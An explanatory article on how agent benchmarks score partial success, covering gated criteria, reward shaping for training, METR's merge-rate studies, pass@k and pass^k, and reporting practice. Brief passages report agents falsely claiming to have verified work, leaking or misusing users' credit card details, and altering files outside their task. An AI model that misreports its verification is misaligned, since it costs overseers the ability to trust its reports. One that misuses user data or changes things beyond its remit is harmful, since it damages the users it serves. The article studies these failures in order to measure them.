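Averaging an agent's completion rate with its average share of the points can give very different agents the same score. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks and earns no points on the others scores 40%, and so does an agent that earns 80% of the points on every task but completes none. Readers who also know the completion rate can calculate the share of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best agent in the paper, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, so its average share of the points was 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. On the tasks it did not complete, it earned only about 26% of the points.

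### Gates for critical requirements

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web research tasks, arranges its checks in a tree. Each branch combines the scores of the checks or smaller branches below it, which the designers mark as critical or non-critical. It uses a *gate-then-average* rule:

- if any critical part fails, the branch scores 0
- if every critical part passes, the branch scores the average of its non-critical parts

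This method treats critical parts as basic conditions rather than progress, so they decide only whether the other parts count. The example run scores 0 because of the bank account number.

A critical requirement can gate one branch of a task instead of the whole task. If an agent must find three laptops and give the price and weight of each, it can lose the credit for the price and weight of a laptop that doesn't exist without losing credit for the other two. However, critical requirements earn no credit when there are non-critical ones beside them, so an agent that meets every critical requirement and none of the others scores 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

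*CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, blocks shortcuts by marking the required operations as critical checks. An agent that guesses an answer or goes straight to a known address fails. This rule suits a test of browsing skill but would be a poor one for a user who wants only the answer.

PPT-Eval, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, uses a softer rule. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found that gate-then-average often gave no credit for real progress. In one task, an agent added the required circle to a slide but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related diagram. Gate-then-average would have scored this attempt 0. Where a branch has both kinds of part, their formula is:

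score = max(0, average of critical parts − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical parts))

Mistakes on non-critical parts can therefore lower the score by at most 0.3. An agent that meets only the critical requirements scores 0.7, compared with 0 under gate-then-average.

Under this formula, the score depends heavily on how many checks the designer calls critical. If four of the ten checks in the example are critical, the run passes three of those four and five of the other six, and scores 0.75 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.70. If the bank account number is the only critical check, the same run scores 0. Adding critical checks that the agent passes therefore reduces the penalty for failing another, whereas under a strict gate one critical failure makes the score zero no matter how many critical checks there are.

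To test their scoring, Gandhi and colleagues had people create several attempts at each of 30 tasks, ranging from no progress to perfect. The scores agreed well with the intended levels, with a Kendall's τ of 0.77. Like Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, but it is calculated by counting the pairs that agree and disagree. The test covered only slides, and it evaluated the checks and the formula together, not separately. The result may not extend to tasks where mistakes are harder to fix, since a payment to the wrong account is harder to correct than a misplaced circle on a slide.

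### Blocking criteria

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, uses a gate based on code review. The maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for tasks in their own repositories (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A *blocker* is a criterion that a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it, such as producing the right result or leaving unrelated files unchanged. Non-blockers include readability and style. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including blockers, so a patch that meets only the blockers still scores above 0.

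The example run scores 0 if the bank account number is a blocker. The rule is only as reasonable as the choice of blockers, and a blocker may cover something a user wouldn't notice. One task asks the agent to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The printed text is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer can fairly reject such a patch, but a reader who wants to know whether the code works would wrongly conclude from the zero that it doesn't.

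The average score is the product of two quantities:

average score = share of runs that pass every blocker × average score of those runs

In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%. That score could come from passing the blockers in half its runs and averaging 91% on those, or from passing them in 65% and averaging 70%. The original release defined a separate pass rate that would distinguish these cases. Cognition publishes the pass rate, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page shows only the combined score.

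### Counting unwanted changes

None of these formulas penalises the changes to the other customer's record unless a designer writes a check for them. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, compare the whole database before and after the run instead. They built 1,697 training tasks, each with a reference run that defines the required changes. If *N* is the number of required changes, *M* the number the agent made correctly and *U* the size of its unwanted changes:

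score = *M* / (*N* + *U*)

The example run scores 8 / (10 + 2) = 0.67. *U* counts every value that an unwanted change affects, so if the run also deleted a customer's record with 30 values, *U* would rise from 2 to 32 and the score would fall to 8/42, or 0.19. An agent that does nothing scores 0, which avoids the problem of giving credit to idle agents. The comparison uses the final state, so a mistake that the agent reverses does not lower the score.

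The formula treats a required change and an unwanted one as roughly interchangeable. A run that makes all ten required changes and two unwanted ones scores 0.83, slightly more than a run that makes eight required changes and no unwanted ones. That ranking is sensible if the unwanted changes are to display settings, but not if they are to strangers' bank details. The penalty also shrinks as the number of required changes grows. One unwanted change lowers an otherwise perfect score to 0.91 on a task with ten required changes, but only to 0.99 on a task with 100. A designer still needs a gate to protect records that must not be changed.

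### A scale with fixed points

Counting checks does not work when a task's result is a measurement, such as a model's error rate. AI4AI-Bench asks agents to improve ten machine-learning training procedures whose results have different units. To average them, Chi and colleagues put each result on a scale where 0 means no skill, 0.1 matches the original procedure (the *baseline*) and 1 is the best possible value. If *x* is the result:

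- up to the baseline: score = 0.1 × (*x* − no skill) / (baseline − no skill)
- above the baseline: score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (*x* − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The example run can't be scored on this scale until someone chooses a baseline. If an existing script gets six of the ten values right, the run scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.55. If the script gets nine right, the run scores 0.09.

The measurement sometimes needs converting before it goes into the formula. One AI4AI-Bench task uses *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, where 1 is perfect. Because perplexity is an exponential quantity, the task measures progress on a logarithmic scale. Reducing perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 30% of the distance to 1 on that scale, which gives a score of 0.37. Without the conversion, the same reduction would cover 71%.

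The steeper slope above the baseline can make an average misleading. Suppose the baseline is a 50% success rate, and an agent raises the rate to 60% on one task and lowers it to 40% on another. Its scores are 0.28 and 0.08, which average 0.18. That is well above the 0.1 given for matching the baseline, although the average success rate has not changed. In the published results, the mean score was 0.166, but 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1. Scores also depend on the chosen optimum. On the task where the optimum is a perplexity of 1, even an excellent agent will score well below 1, because no model can predict ordinary text with certainty.

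### Choosing a formula for the purpose

The table gives the example run's score under each formula that works directly from checks or changes.

| Formula | Score | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass rule | 0 | Estimating how often an agent delivers finished work |
| Plain fraction | 0.80 | Finding out how far failed runs got |
| TheAgentCompany | 0.40 | Ranking agents by one number when finishing matters most |
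| *Mind2Web 2* | 0 | Work whose other parts are worthless if a critical part is wrong |
| PPT-Eval, with four critical checks | 0.70 | Drafts that a person will correct |
| FrontierCode, with the critical check as a blocker | 0 | Comparing the quality of acceptable work |
| StateForge | 0.67 | Agents that can alter records they should leave alone |

For the account update, 0 is the most sensible headline score, because nobody should accept a wrong bank account number. The 0.80 is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

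### Who sets the weights

Critics of ProgramBench have proposed weighting its tests, with perhaps 100 points for a very important test and 1 for a test of a little-used feature. Suppose a program has 20 important tests and 80 minor ones, for a total of 2,080 points. A copy that fails all 80 minor tests scores 96.2%, slightly more than the 95.2% for a copy that fails one important test. A faulty minor test lowers a correct copy's score by less than 0.05 percentage points, whereas under the all-pass rule it lowers the score to zero.

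Weighting tests by importance does not correct for duplicates. Six important tests of date parsing still count one behaviour six times. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets against 129 criteria, deals with this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score. The criteria in a category divide its share according to four levels of importance, so adding criteria does not increase the category's share. When all the criteria apply, their weights range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation.

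Weighting tests means deciding which ones matter most, and ProgramBench's designers declined to judge even which behaviours were reasonable to test. Weighting all 248,853 tests would require far more judgements of the same kind. Other benchmarks have relied on experts. For FrontierCode, project maintainers set the weights for their own projects, as part of more than 40 hours' work on each task. *BankerToolBench* (2026) had at least four experienced bankers from several institutions review each task and agree on its criteria and weights. A maintainer knows what the project would accept, but users may have other priorities, so a panel is better for a benchmark meant to represent a whole profession.

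For a command-line program, records of how often people use each command would be an easier guide to importance. Someone would still have to correct them by hand, since people rarely restore a backup but depend on it when they do. Difficulty is a poor substitute for importance, since agents may fail a test only because it covers something obscure.

The exact weights often have little effect on the ranking. In *BankerToolBench*, every alternative set of weights gave nearly the same order (τ of at least 0.944), and no model moved more than one place. The ranking in *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports, was more sensitive. It has two tiers of criteria, "consensus" and "differentiating", and Claude stayed first under all five weightings that used both. Counting only the consensus criteria put GLM first and reduced agreement with the main ranking to a τ of 0.60. Leaving out a group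 of criteria can therefore change the ranking more than adjusting the group's weight.

If system A scores higher than system B on every component, A ranks above B under any set of positive weights. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), where agents build games from design documents, scores each game by reading the code, replaying recorded actions and playing the game. Under every possible weighting of these three scores, 30 of the 36 pairs of agents keep the same order, and Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra take the first three places. For pairs whose order depends on the weights, *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) recommends ranking the systems under at least three sets of weights and reporting any changes in order.

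### When every run gets the same reward

Developers can reuse benchmark tasks to train agents, with the score as the reward. Many use group-based methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The agent attempts a task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. If every run gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group's rewards.

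Suppose four runs pass 0, 4, 8 and 8 of ten checks. The all-pass rule gives each run a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0. If the reward is the pass rate instead, the advantages are about −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and training favours the two better runs. *SEAL* (2026) proves that even when one run in a group succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward gives all the failed runs the same advantage, however they failed.

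If each run succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that a group of *G* runs gives no information is:

*q*ᴳ + (1 − *q*)ᴳ

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that with eight runs this happens 43% of the time when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when *q* is 0.05. Harder tasks waste a larger share of the computing used on them.

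Partial credit makes rewards vary within many of these groups. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents to cope with tools that fail. It gives an unfinished run up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the run completed. Without that credit, 38% of the training tasks had no variation in reward. A finished run starts at 1 and loses credit for length and repetition. These penalties can lower its score into the partial-credit range, so a very long or repetitive success may earn no more than a failed run that is neither.

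*SETA* (2026) reports a similar effect on command-line tasks. Using the share of tests passed as the reward, with a bonus of 0.2 for passing all of them, raised the proportion of tasks with useful variation from 49% to 86%.

### Whether denser rewards train better agents

Mehta and colleagues trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks, 1,000 of which require changes to an existing repository. On those 1,000 tasks, the reward is the share of checks for the new requirements that the run passes, or zero if the run breaks any tested behaviour that worked before. This prevents the agent from gaining reward by breaking old features to add new ones. A run that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing gets 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks 1 of 100 existing tests gets 0.

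The trained model improved on all six benchmarks in the study. All of them count only complete successes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

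The overall improvement is statistically significant, though the rise on SWE-Marathon is only from one task to five.

The original model's failures were often close to passing, so there was plenty of partial credit to give. Its median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed runs broke nothing. In one task with 20 requirements, the model put two functions in the wrong place. That single mistake caused 16 of 137 tests to fail, so a training reward based on such tests would have penalised it by about 12%.

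Mehta and colleagues made only one training run, so these results show that the method works but not how much of the gain came from partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three smaller models on programming problems, once with an all-pass reward and once with the pass rate as the reward, and tried a second training algorithm on one of the models.

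| Model and algorithm | All-pass reward: solved on one attempt | Pass-rate reward: solved on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% |

The pass-rate reward helped the first model learn faster at the start, but the advantage disappeared. With 16 attempts per problem, models trained on the all-pass reward solved about two percentage points more of the problems in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to the all-pass reward after a third of the training.

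The pass-rate reward did vary between runs, so the problem was what it encouraged. A slow program with the wrong approach can pass far more tests than a program with the right approach and one bug. Li and colleagues used a language model to sort failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those that had taken a wrong approach. In 36.5% of the problems with both kinds, a program with the wrong approach had the highest pass rate. One such program passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time.

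The difference between the two studies may come from their tests. In Mehta and colleagues' tasks, each requirement has its own checks, so a higher pass rate usually means more of the job is done. On a short programming problem, all the tests exercise the same method, so passing more of them can indicate very little progress. Training on Mehta and colleagues' tasks with an all-pass reward would test this explanation.

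### When partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged

A training reward can also lead an agent to prefer partial success to finishing. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, give a condition under which this cannot happen. They divide a reference solution into *n* points, such as the intermediate results of a proof, with the final answer as the last. If φ is the number of points reached so far:

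reward for a segment of the run = φ after the segment − φ before it

The rewards for all the segments add up to the number of points the run has reached by the end.

By itself, this rule could penalise a better solution. With five points, an agent that finds a direct route to the answer might reach only the last point and earn 1, while one that follows the reference but stops just before the answer earns 4. Fu and colleagues therefore also count a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it. Every point leads to the answer, so reaching the answer by any route earns all five.

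They then prove that if some policy (a way of choosing actions) always reaches the answer, the best policies under this reward are the same as under a reward for the answer alone. The total cannot exceed *n*, and a run earns *n* only by reaching the answer, so a policy can average *n* only if it always reaches it. The same argument applies to the pass rate or any other score that reaches its maximum only when the task is complete.

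The method also gives a clearer training signal on long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* points, and an agent reaches each with probability *p* once it has reached the points before it. If the reward depends on the answer alone, the ratio of signal to noise shrinks in proportion to *p*ⁿᐟ². If the reward is the share of points reached, the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. When *p* is 0.5, going from 10 points to 20 divides the first ratio by about 32 and the second by about 1.4. On very hard maths problems, Fu and colleagues' models made no progress when rewarded for the answer alone but improved when rewarded for segments.

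The guarantee depends on a policy that always succeeds, which a real agent may be unable to learn. For example, it might have to choose between a cautious policy that always completes four of five parts and a riskier one that completes all five half the time and none otherwise.

| Reward | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass rule | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pass rate, or share of points | 0.8 | 0.5 |
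| Pass rate plus a bonus of 0.2 for finishing | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| TheAgentCompany's formula | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bench2Robust's formula, without penalties | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The pass rate favours an agent that never finishes. *SETA* adds a bonus of 0.2, but the bonus would have to exceed 0.6 to change that. TheAgentCompany's formula is equivalent to adding a bonus of 1 and halving the total, so it favours the bold policy. Bench2Robust's low limit on credit for unfinished work also favours that policy.

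## Choosing the main number and what to publish with it

Developers try to raise whatever number a leaderboard sorts by, so that number shapes their agents much as a training reward does. It is also the only number most readers remember. ProgramBench uses a strict one, the share of tasks resolved, and defends the choice in some detail.

### The case for a strict number

The official *ProgramBench* site gives four reasons for counting only resolved tasks:

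1. The designers wanted to know whether language models can build programs from scratch, and the share of programs fully built answers that most directly.
2. Every task includes very simple tests, such as whether a flag exists or what the program does when someone asks for help. An average pass rate would therefore be "extremely misleading".
3. A slightly lower bar is still very low on a large task. Some tasks have almost 15,000 tests, so a program that fails 1% of them fails more than 100.
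4. Even one failed test can indicate a serious fault.

The first reason is hard to dispute as long as people quote the score to answer that question. "Rebuilds 7% of the programs" has a fairly definite meaning, but what "passes 60% of the tests" means depends on who wrote the tests.

The second reason is a stronger argument against treating the average as an absolute score than against using it to compare models. Easy tests add about the same amount to the score of every program that runs at all, so they have little effect on the gaps between those programs. *ProgramBench* accepts this and calls the share of tests passed meaningful only for comparing models.

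The third reason applies to the largest tasks. On the median task, 1% is seven tests, and on the smallest it is two. A designer who wants to count near-passes but worries about large tasks could set the threshold as a number of failed tests, say three, instead of a percentage.

The fourth is true, but a single failure can also be trivial. The best copies of gotree failed one test of a rarely used date command. Another program might fail one test because it deletes the user's files. Under a strict score, both programs fail. That is the safer mistake for someone who plans to run the program, but it misleads someone who wants to know how much the agent can do.

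### The case for a graded number

A threshold records only whether a run met it, not how close the run came. On the *ProgramBench* leaderboard of 11 May 2026, GPT 5.5 resolved one task at its "high" reasoning setting and one at "xhigh", so the main column shows no benefit from the extra reasoning. But the model almost resolved 10 tasks at "high" and 27 at "xhigh". McNemar's test gives *p* < 0.01 for that difference, regardless of how much the two sets of tasks overlap.

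Scores near zero also can't track progress, and they can rise with little warning. On ProgramBench, the best almost-resolved rate more than quadrupled in May, months before Vals AI listed an apparent 7% of tasks resolved. That increase was a useful hint that complete solutions were coming, but one benchmark is weak evidence that almost-resolved rates always rise first.

The graded score is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much practical value a given level represents. A mean pass rate can climb from 60% to 80% without the agent finishing any more programs. Which objection matters more depends on how the reader will use the score.

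### Deciding whether to use an agent

Someone who will run the agent's work unattended should start from the strict score, which counts only full passes. A program that handles 95% of invoices correctly and silently corrupts the rest is worse than no program, and its owner gains little from knowing how partial scores are distributed.

The strict score doesn't show how much harm a failure causes, though. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while trying. In the runs they studied, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong card. A company can tolerate many runs in which the agent declines to answer but very few that cause harm, so it needs a separate count of harmful runs when deciding whether to deploy an agent.

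The choice of main number changes if a person will finish the agent's work. An attempt that nearly passes may save that person most of a day, or it may take longer to repair than to rewrite. Pass rates don't measure this, because a failed check counts the same whether it takes a minute or a week to fix.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares passing tests with producing code that a project could accept. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis). The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task and had written tests for their solutions. The agent never saw these tests, and it passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its runs (± 19 percentage points).

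METR took one run from each of 15 tasks and judged by hand whether the project could merge the code as is. None of the 15 could be merged as is, including four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
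| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

(Two of the tasks needed no documentation.) Most of the problems in the passing runs were things that the developers' tests do not measure.

The tests were still informative. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a run's code acceptable, and 26 minutes if the code had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the runs that failed. Code that passed every test was therefore about 20 minutes closer to usable, but about a third of the original job remained.

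In the same study, an all-pass rule ranks one agent solution below another that METR estimated would take longer to fix. The lower-ranked solution was for a hypothesis task to support type aliases, which are names that Python programmers give to more complicated types. It handled simple and nested aliases but ignored any custom behaviour that a user had registered for an alias, so it failed two of the test functions. METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix. The higher-ranked solution, for another task, was a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. It worked, but it lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting errors, which METR estimated would take 30 minutes to fix.

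METR's own result should be read with the same caution as any other score of zero. "Mergeable" here means free of all five problems, which is an all-pass rule, so zero out of 15 does not distinguish a 15-minute repair from a much longer one. The sample is also tiny, and if the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the mergeable rate is about 18% for all runs like these and about 53% for those that pass the tests. METR's first chart showed a confidence interval of zero to zero, which METR later corrected. METR staff reviewed the work, the projects had unusually high standards, and the agent had only one attempt.

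A later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed several of these problems. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) without knowing who or what had written them. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had produced them for 95 tasks, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests.

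They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this as a baseline and divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. On that scale, the average merge rate was 24 points below the average test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. (With only 47 human patches, the baseline has a margin of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out.)

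METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still around half of their test scores, so the gap does not come only from fussiness about the last few details.

The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. The maintainers looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid one on only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 18%. The rate is probably higher where nobody has vetted the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because their writers wanted to confirm one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

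METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since a human developer gets feedback and revises, and better prompts might have fixed many of the faults. The models are now old, but the comparison covers the most widely quoted strict score of its period. For deployment decisions, that score was closer to an upper limit on the amount of usable work than to an estimate of it.

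### Forecasting and debugging

Forecasters need a measure that shows progress before models fully have a capability, which favours graded measures. In METR's review, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but a substantial share of the failures moved from "fails the tests" to "works, but the code quality is poor" (METR). A strict measure like the merge rate would have missed this advance.

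Easy tests inflate a graded score, which makes it an unreliable predictor of finished work. Forecasting from the cumulative curve at several thresholds is safer, because movement from 75% to 95% of checks is much better evidence of approaching completion than movement from 20% to 40%. Forecasters should also be wary of differences between trends. METR found that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

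The strict score is nearly useless for debugging, and ProgramBench's designers agree that the other measures should be used to diagnose and improve models. An average pass rate isn't much better, because developers need to know which checks failed and what the agent was doing at the time. Aich, a researcher at Snorkel AI, describes runs in which Claude Fable 5.1 had a substantially correct solution but failed at the end because it broke its own terminal, claimed to have verified something without doing so, or missed an unstated convention. The first two problems call for changes to how the agent works, while the third may be a fault in the task.

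Of the three uses, only deployment needs a strict main number, but that is reason enough to keep one wherever a benchmark claims to measure finished work, because readers will take the top-line figure for a success rate whatever the small print says. The exception is a leaderboard where hardly any system solves a task. *ProgramBench* sorts by resolved tasks, then by almost resolved tasks, then by average pass rate. A system with one resolved task therefore ranks above every system with none, however many programs the others nearly finished. Until some systems solve at least six tasks, the fewest that can reliably distinguish a system from one that solves none, it would be fairer to show them as tied on the strict score and order them by almost resolved tasks.

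### Success in any of *k* runs and in all of them

The average success rate also hides how an agent's successes are distributed over repeated attempts. Two measures recover this. *Any-of-k*, usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds. *All-of-k*, written pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then:

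- any-of-*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- all-of-*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. For an agent that succeeds in three of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Three of the pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so all-of-2 is 0.3 and any-of-2 is 0.9. (C(*a*, *b*) is 0 when *b* is larger than *a*.)

*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) ran each agent five times on 101 bugs in Microsoft's business software. GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65.1% of the bugs on average, and 50.5% in all five runs. If it had been equally likely to fix every bug, it would have fixed only 12% in all five runs, so successes clustered by task here too. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.8% and 59.8%, but fixed 49.5% and 38.6% in all five runs. The two attempted slightly different versions of the benchmark,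 so that comparison is less certain.

Sun and Hansen leave out any-of-*k* because an engineer cares whether an agent works when asked, not whether one of many retries succeeds. That choice suits their setting, but not a user with good automatic tests, who can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes. On one set of recent software problems, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) lists average rates of 52.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.7% for GPT-5.2, but any-of-5 rates of 70.8% and 58.3%. On the problems each model solved at least once, GPT-5.2 therefore succeeded in about 89% of its runs and Opus in about 75%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 48 problems, in which case the any-of-5 gap is only six problems.

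As *k* increases, any-of-*k* never falls and all-of-*k* never rises, so neither score can be interpreted without *k*. Any-of-*k* also needs to be published with the cost of *k* runs.

### A reporting procedure

A publisher who has saved every run can prepare a complete report in eight steps:

1. Give the strict score first, as a count as well as a percentage, with an interval that treats the tasks as a sample.
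2. Plot the cumulative curve of pass rates for each system, and keep failed and unfinished runs in it.
3. State the share of runs that reach a few fixed thresholds, chosen before anyone has seen the results.
4. Report any-of-*k* and all-of-*k* for the same *k* on every system.
5. Count the runs that did harm, by whatever definition suits the tasks, separately from the other failures.
6. Give the cost and time per run, the limits on both, and the share of runs that hit a limit.
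7. Name the version of the benchmark, the tasks used, the scaffold and its version, the model and its reasoning setting, and any rule for retries, refusals or crashes.
8. Release the result of every check in every run, with the logs and a licence that lets others reuse them.

Three runs per task are enough for the fourth step. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) added any-of-3, all-of-3 and cost curves to its Senior SWE-bench leaderboard. Cost belongs beside the score because models with similar scores can differ widely in cost. MiniMax M3 solved 21.1% of the tasks for $0.09 of output per task, or about $0.43 per success. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18.1% for $2.53 per task, or about $14 per success.

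The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, is the most thorough example of the sixth step. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000, and plotted accuracy against cost for each benchmark. The most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on only one of the nine. On one set of web tasks, one agent cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The team publishes token counts as well as dollar costs because prices change quickly, and warns that its timings are unreliable because it ran so many agents in parallel.

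Princeton HAL's live tables are good but not perfect. In the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* table, each row gives accuracy, cost, the number of runs (here, passes through the whole benchmark) and a link to the logs. Claude Opus 4.1 has two passes and a score of 61%, plus or minus seven points. The page calls this range a confidence interval, but its ends are just the two results, 54% and 68%. Most of the other rows have one pass and no range. A reader could easily mistake those scores for the more precise ones, although the Opus row shows that two passes can differ by 14 points.

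Changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking, as it did for MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, and a new version of the same scaffold can make older and newer scores incomparable. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and greatly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its older and newer scores are not directly comparable, as it notes at the top of the page. Claude Sonnet 4.6's almost-resolved rate on ProgramBench is 1.6% in the paper and 1.0% on the leaderboard a few days later. A version number beside each score would help readers find out what changed.

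Rules for unfinished runs are easy to overlook. Sun and Hansen repeat any run that produces no submission, including one that never stops, until they get one. This keeps machine failures out of the scores, but it also favours an agent that often gets stuck, because its stuck runs aren't counted. They disclose the rule, so a reader can allow for it. Publishing the number of repeats per agent would show whether the rule affects the scores.

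Publishing the result of every check lets other people run analyses that the publisher didn't think of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that such data should be standard, and supports this with an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* is larger, with 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks. For HealthAdminBench, which has 135 healthcare office tasks, it keeps two verdicts, one under the original strict rule and one without the checks on how the agent did the work, so readers can see how much those checks lower each agent's score.

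The data bank's *ProgramBench* entry also shows why the licence matters. The lab is withholding some of the underlying tables because the publisher released the original result files without redistribution terms, which would have taken one line to state.

Logs show faults that a table of results would not. Kapoor and colleagues found that one published scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark, and they dropped its results after paying for the runs. In three other benchmarks, agents had hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks, so some of those zero scores may have had little to do with the agents.

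### A model results table

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with 50 to 400 checks each. Each of four systems runs every task three times, with a two-hour limit per run. The publisher lists the benchmark version and each system's model, scaffold and settings above the table.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs that pass every check** | 12% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| 95% interval | 7–20% | 6–19% | 0.2–5% | 0.2–5% |
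| Runs that pass at least 99% | 13% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Runs that pass at least 95% | 15% | 33% | 31% | 2% |
| Runs that pass at least 75% | 24% | 58% | 62% | 7% |
| Runs that pass at least 50% | 38% | 74% | 80% | 25% |
| Mean pass rate | 42% | 70% | 73% | 33% |
| Tasks solved in any of 3 runs | 14 | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Tasks solved in all 3 runs | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs that altered files outside the task | 1% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
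| Runs stopped by the time limit | 2% | 5% | 4% | 48% |
| Cost per run | $3.60 | $1.10 | $0.90 | $2.00 |
| Cost per full pass | $30 | $10 | $90 | $200 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, computed as if each of the 100 tasks had been run once. They are a little too wide because the repeated runs add some information.

A and B tie on the main number, but A solves ten tasks every time and B only two. McNemar's test finds that difference significant whether or not the tasks overlap, so someone who can't check the results should choose A. Someone with a reliable checker might prefer B, since three runs of B cost $3.30 per task and solve 24 tasks at least once, while one run of A costs $3.60 per task and solves 12 on average. Whether B's lead over A in any-of-3, 24 tasks to 14, is more than luck depends on how many tasks both solved, which the task-by-task file shows. The *p*-value is 0.002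 if B solved all of A's 14 tasks and about 0.14 if it solved none of them.

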